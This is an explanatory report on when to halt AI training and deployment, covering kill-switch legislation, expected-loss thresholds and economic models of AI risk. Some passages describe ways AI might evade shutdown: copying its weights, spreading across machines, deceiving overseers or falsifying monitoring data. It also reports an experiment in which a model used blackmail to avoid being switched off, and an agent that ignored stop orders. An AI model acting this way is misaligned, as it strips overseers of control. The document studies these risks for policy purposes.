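# Deciding when to halt AI when delay may be irreversible

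## What does it mean to halt AI, and why might waiting be irreversible?

Halting artificial intelligence (AI) means stopping the training of AI systems, the use of existing ones, or both. A government may order a halt, or a company may choose one. Supporters of a halt, or of the legal power to order one, point to the chance of a catastrophe, which here means an outcome of AI that nobody can undo, such as permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Opponents point to the benefits a halt would interrupt and the chance that the systems would never have caused a catastrophe.

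Decision-makers can usually expect to know more about the danger next year, and for most decisions that is a good reason to wait. The reason is weaker if the recovery window, the period in which a halt would still prevent the catastrophe, may close before the evidence arrives. Environmental economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, such as whether to flood a valley for a dam, and decision theorists, statisticians and psychologists have each worked on parts of the problem.

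### Training, deployment and running systems

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust over weeks or months of training. Halting training stops this work on new models. Users of existing systems notice nothing on the first day, but the developer pays for idle chips and staff, and everyone gets the next model later. Restarting is technically easy because developers save copies of the weights during training and can resume from the latest one. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, said it would delay the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*.

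Deployment means releasing a finished model to users. Withholding a model that nobody uses yet loses the developer revenue and denies the public a benefit it has not come to rely on, and the developer can release the model later with little more than a decision. Even under a deployment halt, however, an unreleased model can still do harm from inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

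Switching off widely used systems causes the most immediate harm, since every firm, hospital and household that relies on them loses them at the same time. The Indian Express (2026) notes that power grids and financial systems are so interconnected that an abrupt shutdown could disrupt daily life and might even open the door to cyberattacks. The software is easy to restart if someone has kept the weights, but interrupted work and lost customers take longer to recover. If an order required the weights to be destroyed, the developer would have to train the model again. In *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) contrast cutting power to a single chip with cutting it to an entire data centre, and warn that broader interventions may do more collateral damage.

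Actual proposals combine these kinds of halt. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune advanced systems until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. It generally covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and it would also bar the deployment of unreleased ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The department could separately order dangerous systems taken offline or shut down, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. In the rest of this report, a full halt means stopping both the training and the running of AI systems, and C stands for its cost.

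### Shutdown powers in late 2026

Halting AI became a practical question in the United States in the second half of 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 23, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order; the bill was still in committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reported. In California, recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on November 18 would let state officials halt a model if they had compelling evidence that it was about to cause catastrophic harm, or that people were in serious danger of losing control of it. The order would stay in force while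 a court reviewed it, and officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, which Newsom wants within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. On December 2, Bernie Sanders called on the Senate floor for a pause on advanced AI, and he plans to revive his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. It is less clear how far such orders could reach. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" but that a global one would be "an almost impossible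 thing to do".

### The two errors

Suppose a decision-maker must either order a full halt to AI development or let it continue, without knowing whether the systems are dangerous, meaning that they would cause the catastrophe if nobody stopped them. Let L be the loss from the catastrophe, in the same units as C, and suppose a halt ordered now has a 90% chance of preventing it.

| | The systems are dangerous | The systems are safe |
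|---|---|---|
| Halt now | Lose C, and also L if the halt fails (probability 0.1) | False alarm: lose C |
| Continue | Missed alarm: lose L | Lose nothing |

A false alarm is a halt ordered when the systems were not dangerous. A missed alarm is a failure to halt dangerous systems before the recovery window closes, whether the halt comes too late or never. These resemble what statisticians call type I and type II errors, and the same trade-off applies. With evidence of a given quality, demanding stronger proof before halting leads to fewer false alarms but more missed alarms, and only better evidence can reduce both. California's "compelling evidence" test would set a fairly high bar for halting.

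The table simplifies greatly. Danger and halts both come in degrees. For example, disconnecting one misbehaving agent may do almost no harm, even if the alarm was false. The outcome also doesn't always reveal which cell the decision-maker was in. If officials halt the systems and no catastrophe follows, the public can't tell from that whether the halt prevented one or was unnecessary.

### Why a halt may stop working

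*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists the steps for shutting down a running system in order of severity. Someone must first notice that something is wrong. The developer or its cloud provider can then disconnect the system and revoke its credentials, and the developer can shut down the model. If those measures fail, the data-centre operator can shut the facility, the authorities can compel network companies to cut its connections, and as a last resort a utility can cut the electricity. Each step can fail. For example, the system may hold accounts that no human knows about, or a single overlooked network path may keep it online. Even cutting the grid may achieve little, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if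 an AI system escaped control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could swiftly cut its power within the law.

The claim that waiting makes matters worse rests on several hypotheses about how these steps will fare over time, one of which concerns copies. A model's weights are files, and a developer's off switch does not reach copies on machines the developer does not control. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could host a copy are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the places that could have produced it. Some developers also publish their weights. Phillips reported that on December 1 Amazon unveiled Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion weights that customers can run on their own hardware. Nobody in that report calls Ergo dangerous, but once people have downloaded a model like it, no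 single company can recall it. California's own report acknowledges that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

How much this shortens the recovery window depends on hardware and speed. At one byte per weight, Ergo needs about 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than a household computer has, so most copies of a model that size would sit on servers whose owners could unplug them. Vermeer told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far. He is much less hopeful about a system that has already spread around the world, and concluded in a November 2025 RAND paper that existing technical tools were unlikely to offer a reliable remedy. Colgan and colleagues write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other computers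 faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The length of the recovery window then depends as much on how quickly officials act as on what the system can do.

Dependence is a different mechanism, because the off switch still works but people become less willing to use it. As more hospitals, banks and public offices build their work around AI, C rises, and at some point no official may be willing to accept it. Vermeer already sees a version of this in companies, whose incentives, he told Hall, "are just not aligned to use a kill switch if you had one". The hypothesis is plausible but easy to overstate, because a halt remains possible even when C is high. Governments also have some control over C, since they can require essential services to keep a fallback and look for what Feldgoise and colleagues call the least disruptive intervention that will end the incident.

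If a few companies in one country lead the field, an order to those companies stops most of the most advanced work. The same order stops less of it once competitors elsewhere catch up, which is a reason to act early. But a halt in only one country gives its rivals time to catch up, and The Standard reports that critics of the Sanders bill warn that slowing American development could weaken competitiveness. Both arguments are weaker if the rivals halt too. The bill therefore calls for international agreements, and according to Phillips, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, asked this winter for shared safety standards so that caution would not put a company at a disadvantage. Much of the disagreement is about whether such agreements are achievable.

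The most contested hypothesis is that AI systems will become able to resist being shut down. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or feed its operators false monitoring data so that nobody sees a reason to act. Several failures that seem unrelated could then happen together. There is evidence of some of the behaviour this would require. The Indian Express cites research that Anthropic published in 2025, in which one of its models was willing to use blackmail and deception when its continued operation was under threat. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 an AI agent deleted emails in bulk while its user, a Meta employee whose job is to keep agents under control, repeatedly told it to stop. But Anthropic's result came from an experiment, and the email agent stopped when its user forcibly shut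 it down. Neither case shows a system withstanding a determined attempt to switch it off.

Halting AI may also become easier. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips could stop working unless they receive a message from the authorities every minute, although The Indian Express warns that such design changes could take years. OpenAI says it is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). California's recommendations would make large developers demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If governments and companies build these mechanisms, a halt in 2029 might work better than one today, at least against systems that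 still run on known hardware. The probability of 0.9 in the example is an assumption about the present, and people disagree about whether it will rise or fall.

### Probability of danger, expected loss and hazard rate

The probability of danger, p, is the chance that the systems belong in the left-hand column of the table. The expected loss of an action is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Continuing has an expected loss of pL. Halting brings a loss of C whether or not the systems are dangerous, and if they are, the catastrophe still happens one time in ten, so its expected loss is C + 0.1pL. If the loss from the catastrophe, L, is 100 times C and p is 5 percent, the expected loss is 5C for continuing and 1.5C for halting. The break-even probability is the value of p at which the two expected losses are equal.

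A single probability of catastrophe, p, does not show when the catastrophe is likely to happen, which matters when choosing between halting now and halting later. The hazard rate shows how the danger is spread over time. It is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens at a particular moment, if it has not happened already. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability that the catastrophe happens during the period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. The formula comes from cutting the period into n short steps, each with a chance H/n of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − H/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−H) as the steps get shorter.

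A hazard rate of 4 percent a year for three years gives a total hazard of H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the later hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. The difference hardly matters when H is small, but at H = 1 the probability is 63 percent. Hazard rates of 1, 3 and 8 percent in successive years also add up to 0.12, but the risk in the first year is only about a quarter of what it would be at a steady 4 percent.

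All of these calculations need numbers, which are in dispute for AI because nobody can estimate them by averaging past AI catastrophes. On the day of his speech, Sanders said AI's creators believe it has "a significant chance of eliminating our species", according to Phillips, whereas a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), traces the push for kill switches to science fiction scenarios. Deep uncertainty means that the parties cannot agree on, or do not trust, any single set of probabilities. In ordinary risk, such as a dice game, everyone accepts the odds and argues only about the stakes. The uncertainty about AI extends beyond p, the chance that the systems are dangerous, because nobody has tested a full halt and the chance that one would work is also a matter of judgement.

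## How is the break-even probability for a halt worked out?

Suppose the decision-maker can choose only once, between a full halt now and no halt at all. Continuing has an expected loss of pL, as before. If q is the probability that a halt prevents the catastrophe, halting has an expected loss of C + (1 − q)pL. Halting is the better choice when that sum is less than pL. Subtracting (1 − q)pL from both sides gives C < qpL, so the rule is to halt when

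p > C / (qL).

The running example sets q at 0.9. If the loss from the catastrophe, L, is 100 times the cost of the halt, C, the break-even probability is 1/(0.9 × 100), or 1.1 percent. It is 0.11 percent if L is 1,000 times C, 11 percent if L is 10 times C, and 56 percent if L is twice C. When L is less than about 1.1 times C, the break-even probability is above 100 percent, so the halt would cost more than it would be expected to save even if the systems were certain to be dangerous.

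Choosing figures for C and L is a separate problem, but the arithmetic is the same whichever figures go in.

### The same rule in weather forecasting and medicine

Meteorologists have used a version of this rule for decades. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. In the model, someone can either pay C for protection against bad weather or risk losing L. Carter's *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972) credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that protecting whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L gives the lowest expense over many decisions.

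Richardson lists cost–loss ratios that researchers have estimated for real users, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards (from work by Allan Murphy in 1977) and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should send out its lorries when the chance of ice passes 12.5 percent, although no ice will form on most such nights. If L is 100 times C, the ratio is 0.01, at the bottom of Richardson's range.

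The simplest weather model assumes that protection always works. Richardson also covers protection that prevents only part of the loss. In that case, the break-even probability is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting can prevent, which for a halt is C/(qL).

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer reached a similar rule in 1975 for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule as treating when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. For a halt, H is C, and B is qL − C because halting dangerous systems prevents an average loss of qL but still costs C. Substituting these values gives C/(qL) again. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical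 decision making* (1980) adds diagnostic tests. The doctor does nothing below a lower threshold, treats at once above an upper one, and orders a test in between. The formula for a once-and-for-all halt has no such middle range because it leaves out the option of gathering evidence first.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn about double counting. Doctors define some diseases by the outcome that treatment should prevent, so the chance of that outcome can be counted twice. A similar mistake is easy to make with AI. In the formula, p is the chance that the systems would cause the catastrophe if nobody stopped them, but an expert may instead estimate the chance that they will be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. If only one misaligned system in five would cause the catastrophe, and L is 100 times C, a halt is worthwhile when the chance of misalignment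 exceeds 5.6 percent, rather than 1.1 percent. But if the expert's figure already allows for the one-in-five chance, applying it again would make the threshold five times too high.

According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not used the model widely because its thresholds often look implausibly different from the ones they act on. Officials might react the same way to a threshold of 0.11 percent. Such a reaction could mean that the formula omits something important, or that people are bad at acting on small probabilities.

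### A halt that could itself cause a catastrophe

One thing the formula omits is the chance that a halt leads to an outcome as bad as the one it should prevent. For example, a government might start a war to stop a rival's secret AI programme, or civilisation might collapse under a threat that advanced AI would have helped it survive. If h is the probability that a halt causes such an outcome, the expected loss from halting rises by hL, and the rule becomes: halt when

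p > (C/L + h) / q.

With L at 1,000 times C and h at 1 percent, the threshold is (0.001 + 0.01)/0.9, or 1.2 percent. That is about eleven times the 0.11 percent that applies when h is zero. (Adding the two chances slightly overstates the loss, because a world destroyed by war cannot be destroyed again by AI, but correcting for this changes the threshold by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.)

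| L as a multiple of C | q = 0.9, h = 0 | q = 0.45, h = 0 | q = 0.9, h = 1% | q = 0.9, h = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.22% | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 11% | 22% | 12% | 17% |
| 2 | 56% | never pays | 57% | 61% |

The input that matters most depends on whether C/L or h is larger. When the catastrophe is only twice as bad as the halt, a 1 percent chance that the halt goes disastrously wrong hardly matters, and the dispute is about C and L. When the catastrophe is vastly worse than the halt, h matters far more. If h is 1 percent, raising L from 1,000 times C to a million times C lowers the threshold only from 1.2 to 1.1 percent, because the threshold can never fall below h/q. So the argument that human extinction is too terrible to risk does not settle whether to halt if a halt might also lead to extinction. Halving q doubles every threshold.

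There is no established estimate of h, which should include only the extra danger that the halt creates. If an AI race would make war more likely, a halt could reduce the risk of war, and h could be negative.

*Pausing AI is positive expected value*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives one way to estimate how large h would have to be for building early to be better than waiting. Its author, who supports a pause, puts the chance of a good outcome at 50 percent if developers build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 2034, and at 70 percent if they wait until 2100. The delay would lose about 1 percent of the value of a good future. A commenter objected that civilisation might collapse permanently without advanced AI, and the author replied that allowing for this probably would not change the conclusion. On the post's numbers, building early would be better only if the chance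 of collapse during the wait exceeded about 28 percent. But if waiting improved the odds by only 2 points instead of 20, a 3 percent chance of collapse would be enough, so the 20-point estimate needs much more defence than the omission of h.

### The risk a halt would remove

Equivalently, the rule is to halt when qp − h is greater than C/L. Here, qp − h is the risk the halt would remove minus any risk it would create. This is usually smaller than a person's estimate of the total risk from AI. Someone who puts the total at 20 percent can consistently oppose a halt that would reduce it by only half a percentage point, if C is more than 0.5 percent of L.

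Another LessWrong post, *Guys I might be an e acc*, reaches the opposite conclusion from a similar calculation. ("E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a movement that favours faster technological progress.) The post's rough guess is that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of human extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent, which means 400 million fewer expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. But about 60 million people die each year from all causes, and the post treats these deaths as ending when artificial general intelligence arrives. A ten-year delay therefore adds 600 million deaths, 200 million more than the pause is expected to prevent. In the formula, C/L is 7.5 percent, while the pause removes only 5 percentage points of risk. The result depends heavily on assuming that AI would quickly end ordinary deaths and on leaving future generations out of L.

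How much risk a halt removes also depends on how long it lasts and what happens during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a scenario in which the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent after a 12-month pause. The pause removes 35 of the 75 points, so q is only 0.47, which roughly doubles the break-even probability in the running example.

The benefit of a halt also depends on who halts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader stops advancing its AI for 12 months but continues safety research, the probability falls to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent if both countries pause for that long. The follower makes much of its progress by copying the leader, so it slows down as it gets closer and needs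 the full 12 months to catch up. The leader therefore cannot pause alone for longer without losing its lead. Both countries together can pause for 24 months, which lowers the probability to 7 percent and makes q about 0.91, close to the figure in the running example.

Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. They also depend on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends once one of them completes its development safely. If the follower instead continues its development to the end, even the joint 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent probability of catastrophe. Some national rules increase the risk. In one version, a cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers the danger from its own systems but raises the global probability of catastrophe to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the race, when the follower has highly capable systems and can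 catch up. Because such a cap increases the total risk, no value of L can justify it.

A halt by one company removes less risk than a halt by the whole industry, but it also costs less, and the break-even probability depends on both. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* considers weather warnings that only some people obey. Those people pay for protection and avoid the loss, while the others do neither, so the share who obey cancels out and the threshold stays at C/L. The threshold for halting one AI company would also be C/L if the halt cost a tenth of C and removed a tenth as much risk as a full halt. If rivals carried on with the same work and the halt removed only a hundredth as much risk for the same cost, the threshold would be ten times as high, or 10 percent with L at 100 times C. The second case may be closer to the truth, because a single developer that ignores a halt could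 cause the catastrophe for everyone, whereas a household that ignores a flood warning mostly endangers itself.

Many advocates accept this point. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for a global, collectively enforced halt that might last decades, but concedes that there is not yet enough political will for it. One obstacle is that countries have different thresholds for pausing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the leading country and its rival would each rather pause if the harm from a catastrophe exceeded a certain level, provided the other also paused. In some cases the leader would pause but its rival would keep racing for a chance to overtake it. The two could agree on the probability of danger and still choose differently, because they would lose different things by pausing.

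### Objections to comparing expected losses

Expected loss adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. Patients whom a new drug would have saved might die because of a halt, while continuing exposes people who gain nothing from AI and never agreed to the risk. A company that weighs its own lost revenue against the small part of L that it would bear will set its threshold far higher than society would. The best reply is that the formula can give some losses more weight than others, as Djulbegovic and colleagues do for patients who care more about the harms of a treatment than about those of the disease. If the harms of a halt count double, the threshold at L = 100C rises from 1.1 to 2.2 percent, and extra weight on people who did not consent to the risk lowers it. Weighting answers a complaint about unfair distribution, but it does not answer someone who believes that imposing a risk of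 death without consent is wrong whatever the total, because that person rejects the method itself.

Another objection is that averages make sense only for repeated choices. Carter presents the weather rule as a way to minimise long-run expense, and notes that a business with little capital should protect itself more often because it might not survive a run of losses. This caution can be fairly cheap. For aircraft operations that depended on cloud height over Seattle, he found that the cautious strategy cost 11.2 percent of the losses that protection could have prevented, compared with 10.3 percent for the long-run rule. But after human extinction there would be no later decisions to average over.

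Richardson's account of utility, a measure of how good or bad an outcome is for the person choosing, lets us define the threshold even for a choice that arises only once. It is the probability at which that person is indifferent between accepting C for certain and risking L. People who especially dislike large losses will halt at lower probabilities. If a loss 100 times larger than C counts as 1,000 times worse, the threshold falls from 1.1 to 0.11 percent. So people who object that the choice is unrepeatable often have a reason to halt sooner. That reason is weaker if the halt might itself cause a catastrophe, because the extra weight on large losses then also counts against halting.

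Critics also object to measuring deaths and money on one scale, but governments already do it. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that US regulators generally value a statistical life at $10 million, which implies spending up to $100,000 to remove a 1 percent chance of one death. The losses can also be compared without prices. The accelerationist post counts deaths on both sides, and Richardson's method needs only preferences between outcomes. An official who refuses to compare the losses must still decide whether to halt. If the official accepts that p is 5 percent and q is 0.9 but does not halt, that decision minimises expected loss only if C is at least 4.5 percent of L. The official may answer that the decision followed from a rule, such as never imposing a certain harm to prevent an uncertain one, and not from valuing C and L. In that case the disagreement is about the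 rule, and better estimates of the losses will not resolve it.

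## How much risk of catastrophe would justify an economically ruinous halt?

The risk that would justify an economically ruinous halt depends on the ratio of C, the loss from halting, to L, the loss from the catastrophe. Economists and philosophers have calculated this ratio in several ways, with results from almost zero to 97 percent. Many compare using advanced AI with never using it, and assume that a halt always works. The highest acceptable risk is then C/L, where C is everything people would miss without advanced AI and L is the whole value of a future with it.

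### Economic growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a planner should run an AI that raises consumption per person by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year. He calls these risk figures "completely made up". In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption. A 1 percent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent, so the planner keeps running it. At an annual risk of 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, and the planner never starts.

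As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption, and the planner stops the AI when it is worth ten times as much. The stopping time depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before. The planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

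Jones also considers a single gamble, in which adopting AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The highest acceptable risk is 35 percent when γ is just above 1, 4.9 percent at γ = 2 and 1.9 percent at γ = 3. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the last two figures would rise only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent. The increase is small because extra consumption adds little value. At γ = 2, if a year of life at today's American consumption is worth 6 units, a year with unlimited consumption is worth 7.

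The answer therefore depends heavily on γ, and Jones has a good argument against low values. If γ is 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing, and many economics papers use values above 1.

### Longer lives

The acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also helps people live longer. When Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk is 29 percent at γ = 2 and 26.5 percent at γ = 3. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and avoiding death from cancer brings the same benefit as avoiding death in an AI catastrophe.

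The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes longer life the centre of the argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now. He gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

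(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97.1 percent. In terms of C and L, never launching costs 1,360 of the 1,400 years. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

The result is sensitive to how many years superintelligence would add and how much distant years count. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33.3 percent. Bostrom also tries discounting future years at 3 percent a year, so that more distant years count for less. Under his assumptions, 1,400 years are then worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 years are worth about 18, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 44 percent. That is still very high, but discounting alone has cut the headline figure by more than half.

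In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, assumes people want only their own well-being and never mentions consent. He argues that anyone planning to build superintelligence should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for relatives, but concludes that what grandparents want for their grandchildren and what children want for their parents roughly cancel out. Haggstrom points out that this still leaves out anyone who cares about people not yet born.

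Commenters made similar points under the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the view as a complete ethical standard, but that it could be part of a more complicated one, like one party in a "moral parliament". He also said that his calculation could inform the choice without settling who should make it. One commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. That slightly overstates the problem, because Bostrom's simple rule requires at least a 3 percent chance of success, but a threshold that low does little to prevent such gambles.

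A harder problem for Bostrom and Jones is that both treat a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom writes in a footnote that his probability can stand for the expected share of people who die. Taken literally, his simple rule would then justify killing 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept this, so total years of life cannot be the only thing that matters.

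### How long a halt should last

Bostrom's 97 percent applies to a halt that lasts forever, which would cost far more than a temporary one. His second model allows a delay, during which safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year while people continue to die of other causes. He sets the death rate before superintelligence, m₀, at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, and the rate afterwards, m₁, at 1/1,400. If r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

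(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Under the model, it is best to launch immediately if the risk is already below this level. The table gives Bostrom's waiting times for different starting risks, with the launch level that the formula implies.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
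| 1% | 69% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves nothing, and it soon stops being useful if research works very fast. The 3 percent discount rate matters most when the risk starts at 50 percent, which is above the 44 percent that people would accept at that rate. In that case, the rate lengthens the best wait in the model from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, the best choice in the model is to wait 29 years instead of launching at once, and if research achieves nothing, it is never to launch.

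These waits are too short because Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, so that 2.5 percent of people die every year. The 170,000 daily deaths he reports amount to only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. Most people are young enough that a short delay puts few of them at risk. Using the actual death rate, and allowing for it to rise as today's population ages, lengthens the table's eight-month wait to roughly nine years. This does not affect the comparison between launching now and never launching, but it greatly weakens the case for hurrying.

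Bostrom sums up his preferred policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It comes from a third model, in which safety research speeds up once developers have a system ready to deploy, because they can study the system and use it to help with the work. In one scenario, research reduces the risk by 5 percent a year for five years before the system exists, then by 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the following year, before slowing again. The best pause before deployment lasts 9 months if the risk started at 20 percent and 16 months if it started at 50 percent, so both pauses end after the fastest progress is over. If the developers could also choose how quickly to get the system ready, hurrying would often be best in the model.

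The policy depends on the burst of safety progress, for which Bostrom gives arguments but no measurements. It also requires the recovery window to be open when the system is most capable. If the system could escape or deceive its developers during testing, the best time to pause would be earlier. A developer pausing alone needs a large enough lead over its competitors. Bostrom writes that any lead a company has now is "a small number of months", so a 16-month pause would probably need an agreement among competitors.

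Bostrom gives many ways a pause could backfire. A pause that starts too early may persuade people that pausing is useless, and if chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, the eventual jump in AI capability may be more dangerous. These possibilities lower q, the chance that a halt prevents the catastrophe, or raise h, the chance that the halt causes one. Bostrom does not put numbers on them and says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

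### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's earlier work reached almost the opposite conclusion because it counted future generations. He argued in 2003 that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of human extinction. Haggstrom recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies that the future is worth at least 10¹⁶ lives. If a temporary halt caused a collapse that killed a tenth of the people alive today, C would be 800 million lives, and the break-even probability would be less than a hundred-thousandth of one percent. Whether anyone should act on such tiny probabilities of vast losses is a separate dispute.

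That calculation works only if the halt is temporary. Bostrom's earlier work and the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) are concerned with losing humanity's long-term potential, and a permanent ban could also forfeit much of that potential. In the running example, a 1 percent chance that a temporary halt becomes a permanent ban as bad as extinction brings the break-even probability back to about 1.1 percent.

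Jones likewise finds that giving the future more weight does not always favour a halt. When AI brings unlimited consumption but does not lengthen lives, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk at γ = 3 from 2.6 to 0.9 percent. When AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 27 to 91 percent, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives. In his model, a planner who refuses AI refuses it forever and never gets those benefits another way, so the 91 percent figure does not apply for someone who expects a safer version of AI later.

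The views differ on what is lost by waiting. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder in which the aim is for humanity to survive, so the only loss from waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves less than one in ten for everything else, or somewhat under 0.1 percent a year. If the risk from AI is 20 percent and the other dangers add up to 0.1 percent a year, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.08 percentage points. If only people now alive count, the delay must reduce the risk by about 0.5 points at the actual death rate, or 1.9 points at the rate Bostrom uses.

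### What ruin would cost people alive today

So far, C has mostly consisted of benefits that people do not yet have, but a ruinous halt would also take away some of their current income. Jones's measure of well-being covers this loss too. At γ = 2, losing a quarter of consumption for life is 5.6 percent as bad as death for an average American. Losing half for life is 17 percent as bad, and losing half for ten of the remaining 40 years is about 4 percent as bad. Dividing by 0.9, because the halt might fail, raises the 17 percent to 19 percent.

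A large C therefore raises the break-even probability a great deal, but not to near 100 percent, because people who lose half their income keep most of what extinction would take from them. It would approach 100 percent only if the halt killed people on a similar scale or made life no longer worth living.

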